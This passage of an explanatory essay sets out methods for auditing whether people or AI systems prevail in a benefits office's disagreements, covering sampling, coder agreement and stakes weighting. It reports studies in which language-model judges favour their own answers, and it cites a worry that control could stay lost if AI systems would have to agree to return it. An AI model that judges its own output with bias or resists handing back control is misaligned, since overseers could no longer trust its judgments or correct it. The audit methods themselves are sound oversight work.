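|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: human | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Coder 1: AI | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 180 files, or 90%. But both choose "human" 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if they never read the files. The chance of both choosing "human" would be 0.85 × 0.85, and the chance of both choosing "AI" would be 0.15 × 0.15, which together make 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improve on that:

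kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. This lower figure matters because, in the table, at least one coder saw an AI win in 40 files, but both saw one in only 20. The AI position therefore prevailed in between 10% and 20% of cases, depending on who is right about the disputed files.

The problem gets worse as one result becomes rarer. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, the coders agreed on 90% of labels on average, but alpha was only 0.37. The researchers note that with 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. An office where one side nearly always wins therefore needs a larger set of double-coded files, preferably with extra cases of the rare result.

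### Language models as coders

Double-coding thousands of files is slow, and language models could do much of it. The best evidence that they are good enough comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who had 13 models code texts from 14 political science studies, using the same instructions as three researchers. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

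Models and people also found the same texts difficult. On the easier tasks, models matched a given person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't. Much of the apparent model error may therefore come from unclear texts or rules. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so current models may do better.

The comparison slightly favored the models because the people had no training or practice. A trained team would probably have agreed more. The tasks were also simpler than an audit. Deciding whether a speech mentions taxes is easier than working out from six months of letters and payment records whether a grant survived. An auditor should test models on the office's own files before relying on them.

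A model may also be biased when it codes disputes that involve its own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models ranked it, by 1.22 positions on average. Because these rankings are of the same answer, answer quality can't explain the difference. The bias persisted with and without a scoring guide and was about half as large in simulated consultations.

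Hiding names is therefore not enough, though still sensible. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, revealing names slightly reduced self-preference. Using a related model as the judge may not solve the problem either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs of favouritism in nine of twelve pairings between different models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

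These experiments concern the quality of answers, and nobody seems to have measured how self-preference affects judgments about who won. A model might score a vague compromise as adoption of its own position because it rates that position as more reasonable, which would overstate AI wins. The vendor probably has a commercial interest in understating them, since it would reassure customers and regulators to hear that people usually prevail. The net error could go either way, so it is better to use models from at least two developers that didn't supply the audited system, and to send the files on which the models disagree to people.

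People should also code a random sample of the files on which the models agree, since models can share a mistake. Suppose models code 2,000 disagreements, and the human win rate from their codes is 58%. People then code a random 200 of them. In 16 of these, the models recorded a human win where the people did not, and in 4 they made the opposite error. The models overstated human wins by a net 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 52%, with a margin of error of about 4 points from checking only 200 files. This treats the people's codes as correct, so two people should code each of the 200 files and a third should settle any differences between them.

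### Outcomes that nobody can determine

Coders will be unable to determine the outcome of some disagreements. Suppose that of 400 disagreements, the human position prevailed in 200, the AI position prevailed in 120, 20 ended in a compromise or a third option, and 60 have unknown outcomes. Leaving out the 60 gives a human win rate of 200 out of 340, or 59%. This is accurate only if people won the excluded cases as often as the others, which is doubtful if the missing records mostly concern rushed decisions or private deals.

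The auditor can calculate limits on the rate, as with decisions missing from the sampling frame. The rate is 50% if people won none of the 60 undetermined cases and 65% if they won all of them. The gap between the limits always equals the share of undetermined cases, here 15 percentage points. Random sampling adds further uncertainty, so the range for the whole office is about 45% to 70%.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend the same kind of bounds for texts that careful readers could classify in more than one way. They advise researchers to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative. Wrongly marking a clear case as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, but forcing an ambiguous case into a category may make the range too narrow to include the true figure. An auditor who wants a precise result will be tempted to force ambiguous cases into categories,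 so the codebook should let coders use "cannot be determined" without asking permission.

Wide bounds can still answer some questions. A range of 50% to 65% would be enough to reject a vendor's claim that staff win nine disagreements in ten, at least for the sampled files, but not to establish whether staff win most disagreements across the office. To narrow the range, the auditor could follow up a random 20 of the 60, as with unanswered files, until interviews or bank records settle each one. If people won 5 of the 20, the estimate for all 60 would be 15, and the estimated human win rate would be 215 out of 400, or 54%. Allowing for the small follow-up sample, the rate among the 400 is probably between 52% and 57%.

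## Weighting decisions by their stakes

A win rate of 54% counts every disagreement equally, so a caseworker's win that waives a £20 late fee cancels out a system's win that gets a family evicted. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,220 disagreements in a year, and the auditor sorts them into three groups by how much is at stake in each.

| Group | Disagreements | Human win rate | Stakes weight per case | Share of all stakes |
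|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 90% | 1 | 9.0% |
| Substantial | 380 | 60% | 50 | 17.5% |
| Major | 40 | 25% | 2,000 | 73.5% |

People win 8,820 routine disagreements, 228 substantial ones and 10 major ones, for a total of 9,058 and a human win rate of 88.6%. The stakes-weighted human win rate is the share of the total stakes in the disagreements people win. Here the stakes add up to 108,800, and the disagreements people win account for 40,220, or 37.0%. Both rates are correct, but the first mostly reflects routine disagreements over late fees.

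Weighting can also raise the rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends calibrating human oversight of AI agents to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. In an agency that followed this advice, people might win 25% of routine disagreements and 90% of major ones, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The unweighted rate would then be 26.6% and the weighted rate 78.9%.

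Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks are not always high-stakes, but the result is a reason to check whether people have the most influence over the highest-stakes decisions.

### What goes into a stakes weight

Money is the easiest component of the stakes to record, but it is also easy to misuse. If the auditor weighted cases by the amount paid, every refused claim would have zero weight, so wins by a system that always recommended refusal would not count. The better measure is the difference between the amounts the human and the AI each proposed to pay.

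The number of people a decision affects matters separately from how severely it affects each of them. One grant may affect a household of four, while a change in the fraud threshold may affect 8,000 claimants. For each person, the effect could be a week's delay or the loss of a home. Severity also depends partly on who is affected, because £200 means much more to a tenant in arrears than to a letting company.

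Reversibility is how easily the agency could undo the decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as depending on the action and on how difficult or expensive it is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's signature therefore doesn't make an eviction more reversible. A right of appeal may not help much either if the tenant has to leave before anyone hears the appeal.

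Precedent is a decision's effect on later decisions. If the agency refuses one claimant because a lodger counts as a partner, it may refuse hundreds of others for the same reason. But those later refusals may also be in the sampling frame, in which case the auditor would count the same harm twice. The weight for precedent should cover only later cases that the audit will not count separately.

Canadian government departments must score their automated decision systems with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which covers many of these components. Its 65 risk questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. The answers add up to a percentage, which puts the system in one of four impact levels.

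An auditor could reuse the tool's questions, but not its score. The score covers a whole system, so a late fee and an eviction would get the same number if one system handled both. Questions about impact can contribute at most 52 of the 169 risk points, fewer than the 55 available for questions about data. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so missing information makes a system look safer. The levels also only rank systems. Level IV is worse than Level I, but the tool doesn't measure how much worse.

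To compute a weighted average, auditors need to know how many times more one decision matters than another. They could give a £20 late fee a weight of 1 and ask raters how many such fees would matter as much as the case in front of them. Raters could work this out by multiplying. If losing a home matters as much as 250 late fees per person, the family has four members, and the raters double the figure because the loss is hard to undo, the weight is 4 × 250 × 2, or 2,000.

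The choice of scale has a large effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, the most serious case can count at most ten times as much as the least serious. If the auditor gave the agency's three groups weights of 1, 5 and 10, the weighted human win rate would be 83.1%, close to the unweighted figure.

### Who rates the cases, and when

Managers know the work, but they are also responsible for its results. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risks of AI agents, has the owner of the business line assign an impact score from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersign it. The second signature is a useful check, but both signers work for the institution being audited. A benefits agency would do better to use a small panel with a caseworker, a tenants' adviser and somebody from outside, and to publish how far their ratings differed.

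What that impact score measures would cause a more serious problem in a decisional audit. An agent scores 5 if it produces recommendations for a human decision maker, and 10 if it can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. This is sensible for managing risk, but it gives more weight to decisions that no person reviews. An auditor who used the score would partly build the answer to who prevails into the weights. The stakes of a refusal should be the same whether a caseworker or the software issues it.

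A language model could rate far more cases than a panel could. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 agent actions from 1 to 10, and classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. The ratings were fairly coarse. Responding to fire emergencies had an average risk of 3.6, the same as deploying fixes to live web applications. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records by hand. A model's ratings still seem good enough to sort a register into rough groups before the draw, and the panel can then rate the sampled cases.

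Whoever does the rating must finish before anyone scores the outcomes. Suppose the agency's managers see the results and decide that ten of the thirty major cases the AI won were really only substantial. They may have a plausible argument for each one. The weighted human win rate would rise from 37.0% to 45.0%, although no decision had changed. To prevent this:

1. The auditor gives every decision on the list a provisional weight, using fields such as the amount claimed and the size of the household.
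2. The auditor draws the sample.
3. Two raters read the facts of each sampled case and the two possible outcomes, without learning who favoured which or what the agency did.
4. They rate how much depends on choosing one outcome over the other, and the auditor locks the ratings.
5. Coders then score whose position the agency adopted.

If a case's final weight differs from its provisional one, the auditor uses the final weight but keeps the original selection probability, because the new rating doesn't change the chance the case had of being sampled.

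Scales also change between audits. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Canadian team has repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring algorithm. Revision may improve a scale, but an agency that changes its weights should recalculate earlier years with the new ones. Otherwise people could appear to gain or lose influence only because the weights changed.

### Controversy and importance

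Weighting decisions by how many people argued about them would be much cheaper than convening a panel, but controversy can affect who wins. Schumaker notes that controversy makes officials more likely to respond to public concerns, and thinks the Lawrence sample probably contained too many controversial issues. Some of its issues drew over 100 active participants and others fewer than twenty. Weighting by participation would have given the most influence to the issues on which the public was most likely to succeed. Weighting by media coverage has the same weakness.

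In the benefits agency, staff might argue for weeks about the tone of an automated letter, while a technician lowers a fraud threshold and nobody notices. If decisions were weighted by controversy, the change to the threshold would get almost no weight because so few people knew about it.

Even a plain tally of wins raises the question of how important each decision is. Schumaker's idea of simple equality requires one group's victories to offset another's on issues "of comparable importance", although the same book compares a record of which interests prevail to the standings on a sports page, where each match counts the same.

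### Drawing cases more often and counting them more heavily

Giving important cases a better chance of entering the sample is different from letting them count for more in the result, although both involve a "weight". Sampling them more often provides more evidence about cases of that kind, and the auditor has to correct for the higher chance of selection afterwards, as with the override log.

The usual correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952:

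estimated total = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the quantity measured for case i, πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes that case, and Σ means summing over the sampled cases. The auditor divides each measurement by the case's chance of selection and adds the results, so a case with a one-in-25 chance again counts as 25.

The stakes-weighted human win rate divides one such total by another:

weighted rate = Σ (sᵢhᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (sᵢ / πᵢ)

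In this formula, sᵢ is the stakes weight, and hᵢ is 1 if the agency adopted the human position and 0 otherwise. The numerator estimates the total stakes of the disagreements that people won, and the denominator estimates the total for all disagreements. Dividing by πᵢ corrects for uneven sampling, and multiplying by sᵢ gives higher-stakes disagreements more weight. Because the rate is a ratio of two estimates, it is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

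Suppose the auditor examines 400 of the agency's routine disagreements, 100 of the substantial ones and all 40 major ones. Each sampled routine case then represents 24.5 routine cases, each substantial one represents 3.8, and each major one represents only itself. If people win 360, 60 and 10 of the sampled cases respectively, these 540 cases can produce four different win rates.

| Calculation | Human win rate |
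|---|---|
| Plain count of the sample | 79.6% |
| Corrected for selection only | 88.6% |
| Multiplied by stakes only | 27.4% |
| Both | 37.0% |

The first and third figures describe only the sample. Using the third is the more dangerous mistake, because an auditor who has already multiplied by 2,000 may think the weighting is finished.

An unbiased estimator can still produce poor estimates. In an example from Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling*, three farms grow a total of 42 units of wheat, and a researcher draws a farm at random twice, with unequal probabilities. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates average exactly 42 across all possible samples, but single estimates range from 16.67 to 54.90.

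*The Circus Example* (2000) reproduces a well-known fable by the statistician Basu that takes this to an extreme. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The circus statistician's plan gives an elephant named Sambo a 99% chance of selection and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. If the plan selects Sambo, the estimated total is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If it selects the enormous Jumbo, the estimated total is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

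The plan fails because the chances of selection are unrelated to the elephants' weights. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer (2007), in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*, point out that the estimator would have no sampling error if those chances were exactly proportional to the quantity being measured. That quantity isn't known beforehand, but a related one may be a workable substitute. They suggest that the statistician could have used known elephant weights. In an audit, the provisional stakes weights are the substitute.

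They will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one of the 400 sampled routine files turns out to concern a family's eviction, and the raters score its stakes at 2,000. Because it represents 24.5 files, it adds 49,000 units of stakes, about 31% of the new estimated total. The auditor should keep it in the estimate and search the routine group for similar files, since one eviction among the 400 sampled files suggests there may be around two dozen among all 9,800.

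### Sampling by the pound

Financial auditors have long dealt with populations in which a few items hold most of the value. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of an international text, gives the example of a balance in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The stakes are even more concentrated in the agency's disagreements, 0.4% of which carry 73.5% of the total.

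One of the standard's methods is monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor draws individual pounds and examines the invoice or account containing each one. A larger invoice contains more pounds, so it is more likely to be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a software manual, explains that a $1,000 item is four times as likely to be selected as a $250 item. Statisticians call the general method probability-proportional-to-size sampling.

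The benefits agency could do the same with units of stakes:

1. The auditor lists the 10,220 disagreements and keeps a running total of their weights, which ends at 108,800.
2. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 1,000, and then takes every thousandth unit after it.
3. The auditor examines the disagreement that contains each selected unit.

This selects about 109 units. Each of the 40 major cases contains two selected units, so all 40 enter the sample and account for 80 units. About 19 units are in substantial cases and 10 in routine ones, which brings the sample to roughly 69 files. Every unit has the same chance of selection, so the weighted human win rate is the share of selected units that are in cases people won. It should be near 37%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

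An equal-probability sample of 540 disagreements would be far less informative about the weighted rate, even with nearly eight times as many files. It would contain about two major cases on average, with an 11% chance of containing none, and the usual formula gives the weighted rate a margin of error of more than 40 points. The equal-probability sample would be better for estimating the unweighted rate, though. Penn State's notes point out that sampling by size helps only when the quantity being estimated is related to size.

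The method can't select an account with a balance of zero, because the account contains no pounds to draw. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, auditors usually leave out zero and negative balances and test them separately, since they may reveal omitted transactions or other errors. The equivalent in the agency is a decision with a provisional weight of zero, such as a claim that the software closed before anyone entered an amount. The auditor should give all such cases a small positive weight or draw a separate sample of them.

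### How many major cases to examine

Sampling within the three groups gives the auditor more control over precision. The 95% margin of error for the weighted rate is about

margin = 1.96 × √( Σ Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ × (1 − nₖ/Nₖ) )

For each group k, Wₖ is the group's share of the stakes, pₖ is its human win rate, nₖ is the number of cases examined and Nₖ is the total number of cases. The last factor is zero when the auditor examines every case in a group, because that group then contributes no sampling error.

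With 400 routine cases, 100 substantial ones and all 40 major ones, the weighted rate has a margin of error of less than 2 points. If the auditor saves time by examining only 10 of the major cases, the margin grows to about 17 points. The weighted rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 54%, and each of the 10 major cases moves it by more than 7 points. Skipping 30 of the 540 cases would leave the auditor unable to tell whether people prevail when the stakes are highest.

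Doubling the routine files to 800 leaves the margin at about 1.5 points, while doubling the substantial cases to 200 reduces it to 0.9.

These margins hold only if the number of disagreements in each group is known, and an auditor would usually have to estimate it. If the number of major disagreements could be anywhere from 30 to 50, and people still won a quarter of them, the weighted rate would be between 35.1% and 39.7%. Because there are few major decisions, the agency can remove most of this uncertainty by getting independent judgments on all of them.

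The margins also apply only to the year in question. The forty major cases are all that occurred that year, but they are a small sample of how the agency tends to behave. As a forecast for a similar year, the 37.0% has a margin of about 10 points.

### How far the weights decide the answer

An accountant who samples by the pound relies on recorded amounts, whereas somebody had to decide that an eviction matters as much as 2,000 late fees. The weighted figure of 37.0% therefore depends on the auditor's values. The unweighted 88.6% also depends on a value judgment, because it counts an eviction the same as a late fee, and almost nobody believes the two matter equally.

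The auditor can show how much the choice matters by changing the weight of a major case and leaving the other two weights alone.

| Weight of a major case | Weighted human win rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64.7% |
| 500 | 51.7% |
| 1,000 | 43.9% |
| 2,000 | 37.0% |
| 10,000 | 28.0% |

The rate falls below half once a major case counts for more than 582 routine ones. That threshold also depends on the weight given to a substantial case. It is 468 if that weight is 20, and 772 if it is 100. The auditor can therefore report that the AI position prevails on most of the stakes for anyone who thinks a major case matters more than about 770 routine cases, such as late fees, and does not for anyone who puts the number below about 470. Between those numbers, the answer depends on how much the substantial cases matter. Readers can choose their own weights without accepting the panel's ratings.

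Some findings don't depend on the weights. The three separate rates (90%, 60% and 25%) show that people win less often as more depends on the decision, and any positive weights will give a combined rate between 25% and 90%. The auditor should publish the separate rates first. IAASA's standard similarly requires financial auditors to project errors for each group separately before combining them.

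A single decision with very high stakes is harder to handle. Suppose the agency also had to decide whether to close its emergency housing programme, and the panel gave that disagreement a weight of 100,000. The weighted human win rate would be 67.2% if the minister's position prevailed and 19.3% if the AI system's did. Either figure would mostly reflect who prevailed in that one disagreement. It is better to describe the decision separately and give the rate with and without it. Capping its weight would hide the problem, because the cap would be another value judgment. Financial auditors can also be tempted to set awkward items aside, but IAASA's standard lets them treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances and with a high degree of certainty that it is unrepresentative. Even then, they must consider the error's effect if it remains uncorrected.

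The opposite worry is that weighting gives small decisions too little influence. In the agency's total, 9,800 routine disagreements have less than an eighth of the influence of 40 major ones. If the panel had rated a late fee at 10 instead of 1, the weighted human win rate would be 60.7%, so a modest change in how the panel rates minor cases could reverse the conclusion. IAASA's standard has auditors design samples to allow for errors that are too small to matter individually but may matter in aggregate.

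Adding up small weights may also miss how harms combine. Taking £20 once from each of five families is an annoyance, but taking £20 five times from one family could leave them unable to buy a week's food. The auditor can look for such combined harms by grouping cases by household before rating them. If 3,000 late fees follow from one setting that the auditor has already listed as a rule decision, the panel can rate their combined effect under that decision. The auditor should then leave the fees out of the weighted total for individual cases, so that their stakes count only once.

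## From winning disagreements to holding power

Wins and losses show what an office did but not why, however an auditor weights them. Suppose a caseworker wants to grant a claim, the system recommends refusal, and the office refuses because the ministry has frozen all new grants. The audit correctly counts an AI win under its own rules, but the office would have refused the claim even without the system.

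### Success, influence and luck

A position succeeds when the outcome matches it. It has influence when it changes the outcome, and it is decisive when the outcome would have been different without it. The system's position on the frozen claim succeeded but had no influence on the outcome.

Influence and decisiveness usually go together, but a recommendation can influence a decision without being decisive if something else would have produced the same result. If a caseworker reads a recommendation, changes their mind and refuses a claim, the recommendation caused the refusal. It was not decisive, though, if a supervisor would later have blocked the grant anyway.

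The political philosopher Brian Barry once asked in a title whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. As *power and luck* (2012) quotes the definition, power is an individual's ability "to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person wants. People who get what they want without being able to change anything are lucky. Barry put the relationship as a sum:

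success = luck + decisiveness

Success is the chance of getting an outcome if one tries for it, luck is the chance of getting it without trying, and decisiveness is success minus luck.

The distinction between power and luck is not always clear, and *power and luck* uses the way Barry and another theorist, Keith Dowding, draw it to show the limits of rational-choice accounts of power. The same difficulty arises in the benefits office. If a budget freeze produces the refusals that a strict system recommends, the system looks merely lucky. But if the ministry bought the system because it was strict, the match is no accident, and an auditor should find out who arranged it.

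Barry's definition concerns what people could change, but an audit records only the positions they took. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the range of goals a person could attain, whatever that person wants now. Someone who can choose with certainty among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. A caseworker who could secure any of eight outcomes for a claimant would have 3 bits. One who could secure only a refusal would have 0 bits, even if they wanted a refusal every time and so had a 100% win rate.

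### Showing advice at random

An office can measure how decisive its system's advice is by withholding some of it.

1. The caseworker decides each claim without seeing the AI output, and the software locks the answer.
2. The system produces its recommendation out of sight.
3. Where the two conflict, the software shows the recommendation on a random half of the files and withholds it on the rest.
4. The caseworker makes a final decision on every file.
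5. The auditor compares how often the office adopts the AI option in each half.

Suppose there are 400 initial disagreements, 200 in each half. The office adopts the AI option in 80 of the files where the caseworker saw it (40%) and in 30 of the files where the caseworker did not (15%). In those 30, the caseworker had second thoughts, a new payslip arrived or a supervisor stepped in. Seeing the advice therefore raised the adoption rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. In Barry's terms, the system's success rate is 40%, of which 15 points are luck.

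An ordinary audit of the first half would count 80 wins for the system. The advice produced about 50 of them, but nobody can tell which. The 25 points are also a net effect, since a recommendation may irritate some caseworkers into keeping a view they would otherwise have dropped.

Some real studies come close to this design. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, when people saw a wrong AI assessment first, their verdicts moved by 29 points, although that figure covers all participants, not only those who began by disagreeing with it.

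The Kenyan clinics that Korom and colleagues studied offer a rough field estimate, because the tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. If visits that started red count as conflicts, around 43% ended as the tool advised late in the study where the alerts were visible, compared with around 16% where they were hidden. The 27-point gap is surprisingly close to the invented example, but it includes the effect of the managers' coaching as well as the alerts.

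Other randomised trials measured outcomes rather than who prevailed in disagreements. The court experiment that randomised whether a judge received algorithmic recommendations found no change in the judge's error rate. The recommendations could still have changed many decisions, for example by correcting ten mistakes and causing ten others. The later Kenyan trial compared treatment failures, but whether a patient recovered doesn't show whose plan the clinic followed.

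Trials of this kind are hard to run well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties, and one remedy they document is testing infrastructure that tracks versions. If the vendor updated the benefits office's software halfway through a trial, the auditor would be averaging the effects of two products. A caseworker who sees recommendations on half the files may also learn what the system flags and apply it to the other half, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. Randomising whole teams avoids this, but it takes many more files to reach the same precision. If the software also orders the queue, that order still affects both halves of the files, even where the recommendation is hidden.

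### Matching an outcome and moving it

An office that can't run an experiment may still be able to check whether outcomes change when people's positions change. Researchers who study political representation call this responsiveness, meaning how much more likely a legislator is to vote yes as support among constituents rises. They distinguish it from congruence, which is whether the legislator votes as most constituents would.

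Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, computed both congruence and responsiveness for 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, so legislators and voters had judged the same proposals. Congruence was 66%, meaning legislators voted with their district's majority that often. Across laws and chambers, responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence. For example, California's senators always voted with their district's majority on a 2003 health insurance law and did so only 38.9% of the time on a 1999 insurance law, yet they were more responsive on the 1999 law.

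For example, suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but they later come to want $11. If the government responds to that change by adding a dollar, the wage rises to $12, whereas ignoring the change would leave it exactly where citizens want it.

The same thing can happen in two benefits offices, each with 100 disagreements.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker wants to grant (90 claims) | 81 granted | 54 granted |
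| Caseworker wants to refuse (10 claims) | 9 granted | 0 granted |
| Human win rate | 82% | 64% |
| Difference in grant rates | 0 points | 60 points |

Office A grants 90% of disputed claims whatever its caseworkers think. Its caseworkers win often because they usually favour granting. Caseworkers in Office B win less often, but what claimants receive differs greatly with the caseworker's view.

Matsusaka recommends congruence to researchers who want to know whether legislators vote as their constituents wish. Responsiveness is more useful for auditing influence, but it is still only a correlation, so it does not prove influence. Caseworkers in Office B, for example, may favour granting the stronger claims, which the office would have granted anyway.

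### From "the AI usually wins" to "people have lost control"

Someone who reads that an office adopts the AI position in most disagreements may conclude that its people have lost control. The conclusion needs several steps:

1. The office adopts the AI position in most disagreements.
2. It does so because of the system.
3. The system does not prevail simply by being right.
4. Officials defer to it without being convinced.
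5. Nobody with authority knowingly delegated these decisions while keeping the means to take them back.
6. The AI position does not carry out some other person's wishes.

A decisional audit can establish the first of these, and randomised display provides good evidence on the second, but the others need separate evidence.

Accuracy alone can produce a high rate of AI wins. Suppose the system is right on 90% of claims and caseworkers on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 26% of claims. Only the system is right on 18% of claims, and only the caseworker on 8%. An office that always reached the correct answer would therefore adopt the AI position in 69% of disagreements and the caseworker's in 31%.

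A low human win rate could also be a sign of blind deference. Suppose the system is right in 69 of 100 disagreements. An office that adopts the AI position in exactly those 69 cases has a human win rate of 31%. An office that adopts it in 69 cases chosen at random has the same rate, but would follow the system in about 21 of the 31 cases where it was wrong. To tell the two offices apart, the auditor needs a sample of claims whose correct answer later became clear, and should report how often the office followed the system when it was right and how often when it was wrong.

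Many disputes, such as how much hardship justifies an emergency grant, have no factually correct answer. Even when there is one, accuracy may not be reason enough for the system to prevail. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that a system that does what people intend can still limit their control over the world, by giving its own best solutions more and more influence over what they choose. A caseworker may follow a system because it is always right about which rule applies, and in time stop asking whether the rule is a good one.

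### Persuasion and deference

An official who adopts the AI position may have come to believe in it. Schumaker ranks decisions in Lawrence on a ten-level scale according to how responsibly elected representatives acted. A decision is at level 2 if representatives abandon their own judgment and yield to the city's bureaucrats or notables, against the wishes of citizens and activists, but at level 6 if the same bureaucrats or notables convince them. The official votes could be identical in both cases, so Schumaker interviewed representatives about what they had thought best for the city.

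By this test, Lawrence's notables never prevailed against the preferences of most formal decision makers. Schumaker also compared how closely each group's preferences matched the outcomes of 28 issues with how well those preferences predicted the outcomes when everyone else's were held constant.

| Group | Match with outcomes (correlation) | Direct effect (standardised coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
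| Elected representatives | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Citizens at large | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Notables | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Group leaders | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Individual activists | 0.43 | −0.19 |
| Bureaucrats | 0.33 | −0.24 |

Only the representatives' direct effect was statistically significant. The leaders of organised groups got the outcome they wanted on 70% of issues but had no detectable direct effect. They may have influenced outcomes by persuading representatives, whose views often resembled theirs. The individual coefficients are imprecise because there were only 28 issues and the six sets of preferences overlapped.

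Interviews also have limits. When Lawrence's commission split over dismissing the city manager, Marci Francisco held the deciding vote. Francisco had complaints about the manager's work but knew that dismissing him would bring intense public hostility, and voted to keep him on under closer review. Schumaker accepts Francisco's account of the vote as an independent judgment, but admits that representatives in this position may not always know whether they yielded to pressure.

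The benefits office can ask sooner and more often. After reading the recommendation, caseworkers record on a private form what they would decide if the choice were theirs alone and nobody would question it. In perhaps 50 of the 80 AI wins in the display experiment, the caseworker changed their mind and now favours refusal, though some would have done so without any advice. In the other 30, the caseworker deferred, signing the refusal even though they would still grant the claim.

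Schumaker counts persuasion as a legitimate source of power, which seems fair among people who can argue back. But a fluent explanation can convince a tired caseworker of something false. The auditor should therefore ask the 50 what persuaded them and check their reasons against the file. For example, if a caseworker says they had missed the second payslip, the auditor should check that the file contains one.

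### Delegation that people can take back

Managers may have handed decisions to the system deliberately and for good reasons, since people can gain from delegating. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased Boudreaux's agency by making it possible to build apps and simulations that were previously out of reach. A manager who lets software settle late fees so that staff can spend longer on evictions may end up with more influence over what matters to them.

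A manager who delegates in this way can still have control if they know what the system would decide and can take the decisions back. A clause in the vendor's contract that lets the office switch the system off is weak evidence that the manager can take them back. Boudreaux gives three reasons why lost control might be permanent: the AI systems in charge would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly and complex. The second and third could apply to an ordinary benefits office even if the software didn't resist returning control.

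Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires maintaining expertise and institutional knowledge. An office can test this by picking a team at random each quarter and having it work for a week without the system. Suppose the team decided 400 claims a week before the system arrived and 900 with its help, but now manages 250 without it. The drop from 900 to 250 shows how much output the office would lose by switching the system off. The drop from 400 to 250 is more worrying, because it suggests that the office has lost staff or skill, which a contract clause can't restore.

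The auditor should also ask who chose to delegate. If the manager can revoke the delegation and the caseworkers can't, the manager has kept control, and the caseworkers have lost influence because of the manager's choice.

### Other people's wishes

When an AI system prevails in a disagreement, it may be carrying out someone else's wishes. The audit already leaves out refusals that depend only on a cut-off the ministry chose, but wishes can also enter a system less visibly, through a vendor's instructions or the past decisions it learned from. Suppose the ministry told the vendor to make the system sceptical of irregular incomes, and the system then prevails over caseworkers in 100 disputes about such incomes. Influence has moved from caseworkers to the ministry. That may be bad, and claimants might have preferred the caseworkers, but people have not lost control to software.

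A system may do something a ministry never meant, even when its instruction traces back to that ministry. A better test than tracing is to have the ministry ask for softer recommendations on irregular incomes. The vendor then changes the instruction in a copy of the system and reruns 200 past claims. If the recommendations soften as the ministry asked, the system was following the ministry's wishes. If they barely change, the pattern comes from somewhere else, and the ministry has less control over the system than it supposes.

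### When people usually win

A high human win rate can be equally misleading. In the example of the benefits agency with the late fees and evictions, people won most disagreements but few of the major ones. People may also win most disagreements over which option to choose, but only after the software has removed other options from the list.

People, like systems, can win disagreements by luck. An office could estimate how decisive its caseworkers are by running the display experiment in reverse, on trial decisions that affect nobody. Supervisors would review disputed refusals, with the caseworker's objection included in a random half of the files. If supervisors overturn 60% of refusals when they see an objection and 50% when they don't, the objections account for only 10 points of the caseworkers' 60% win rate.

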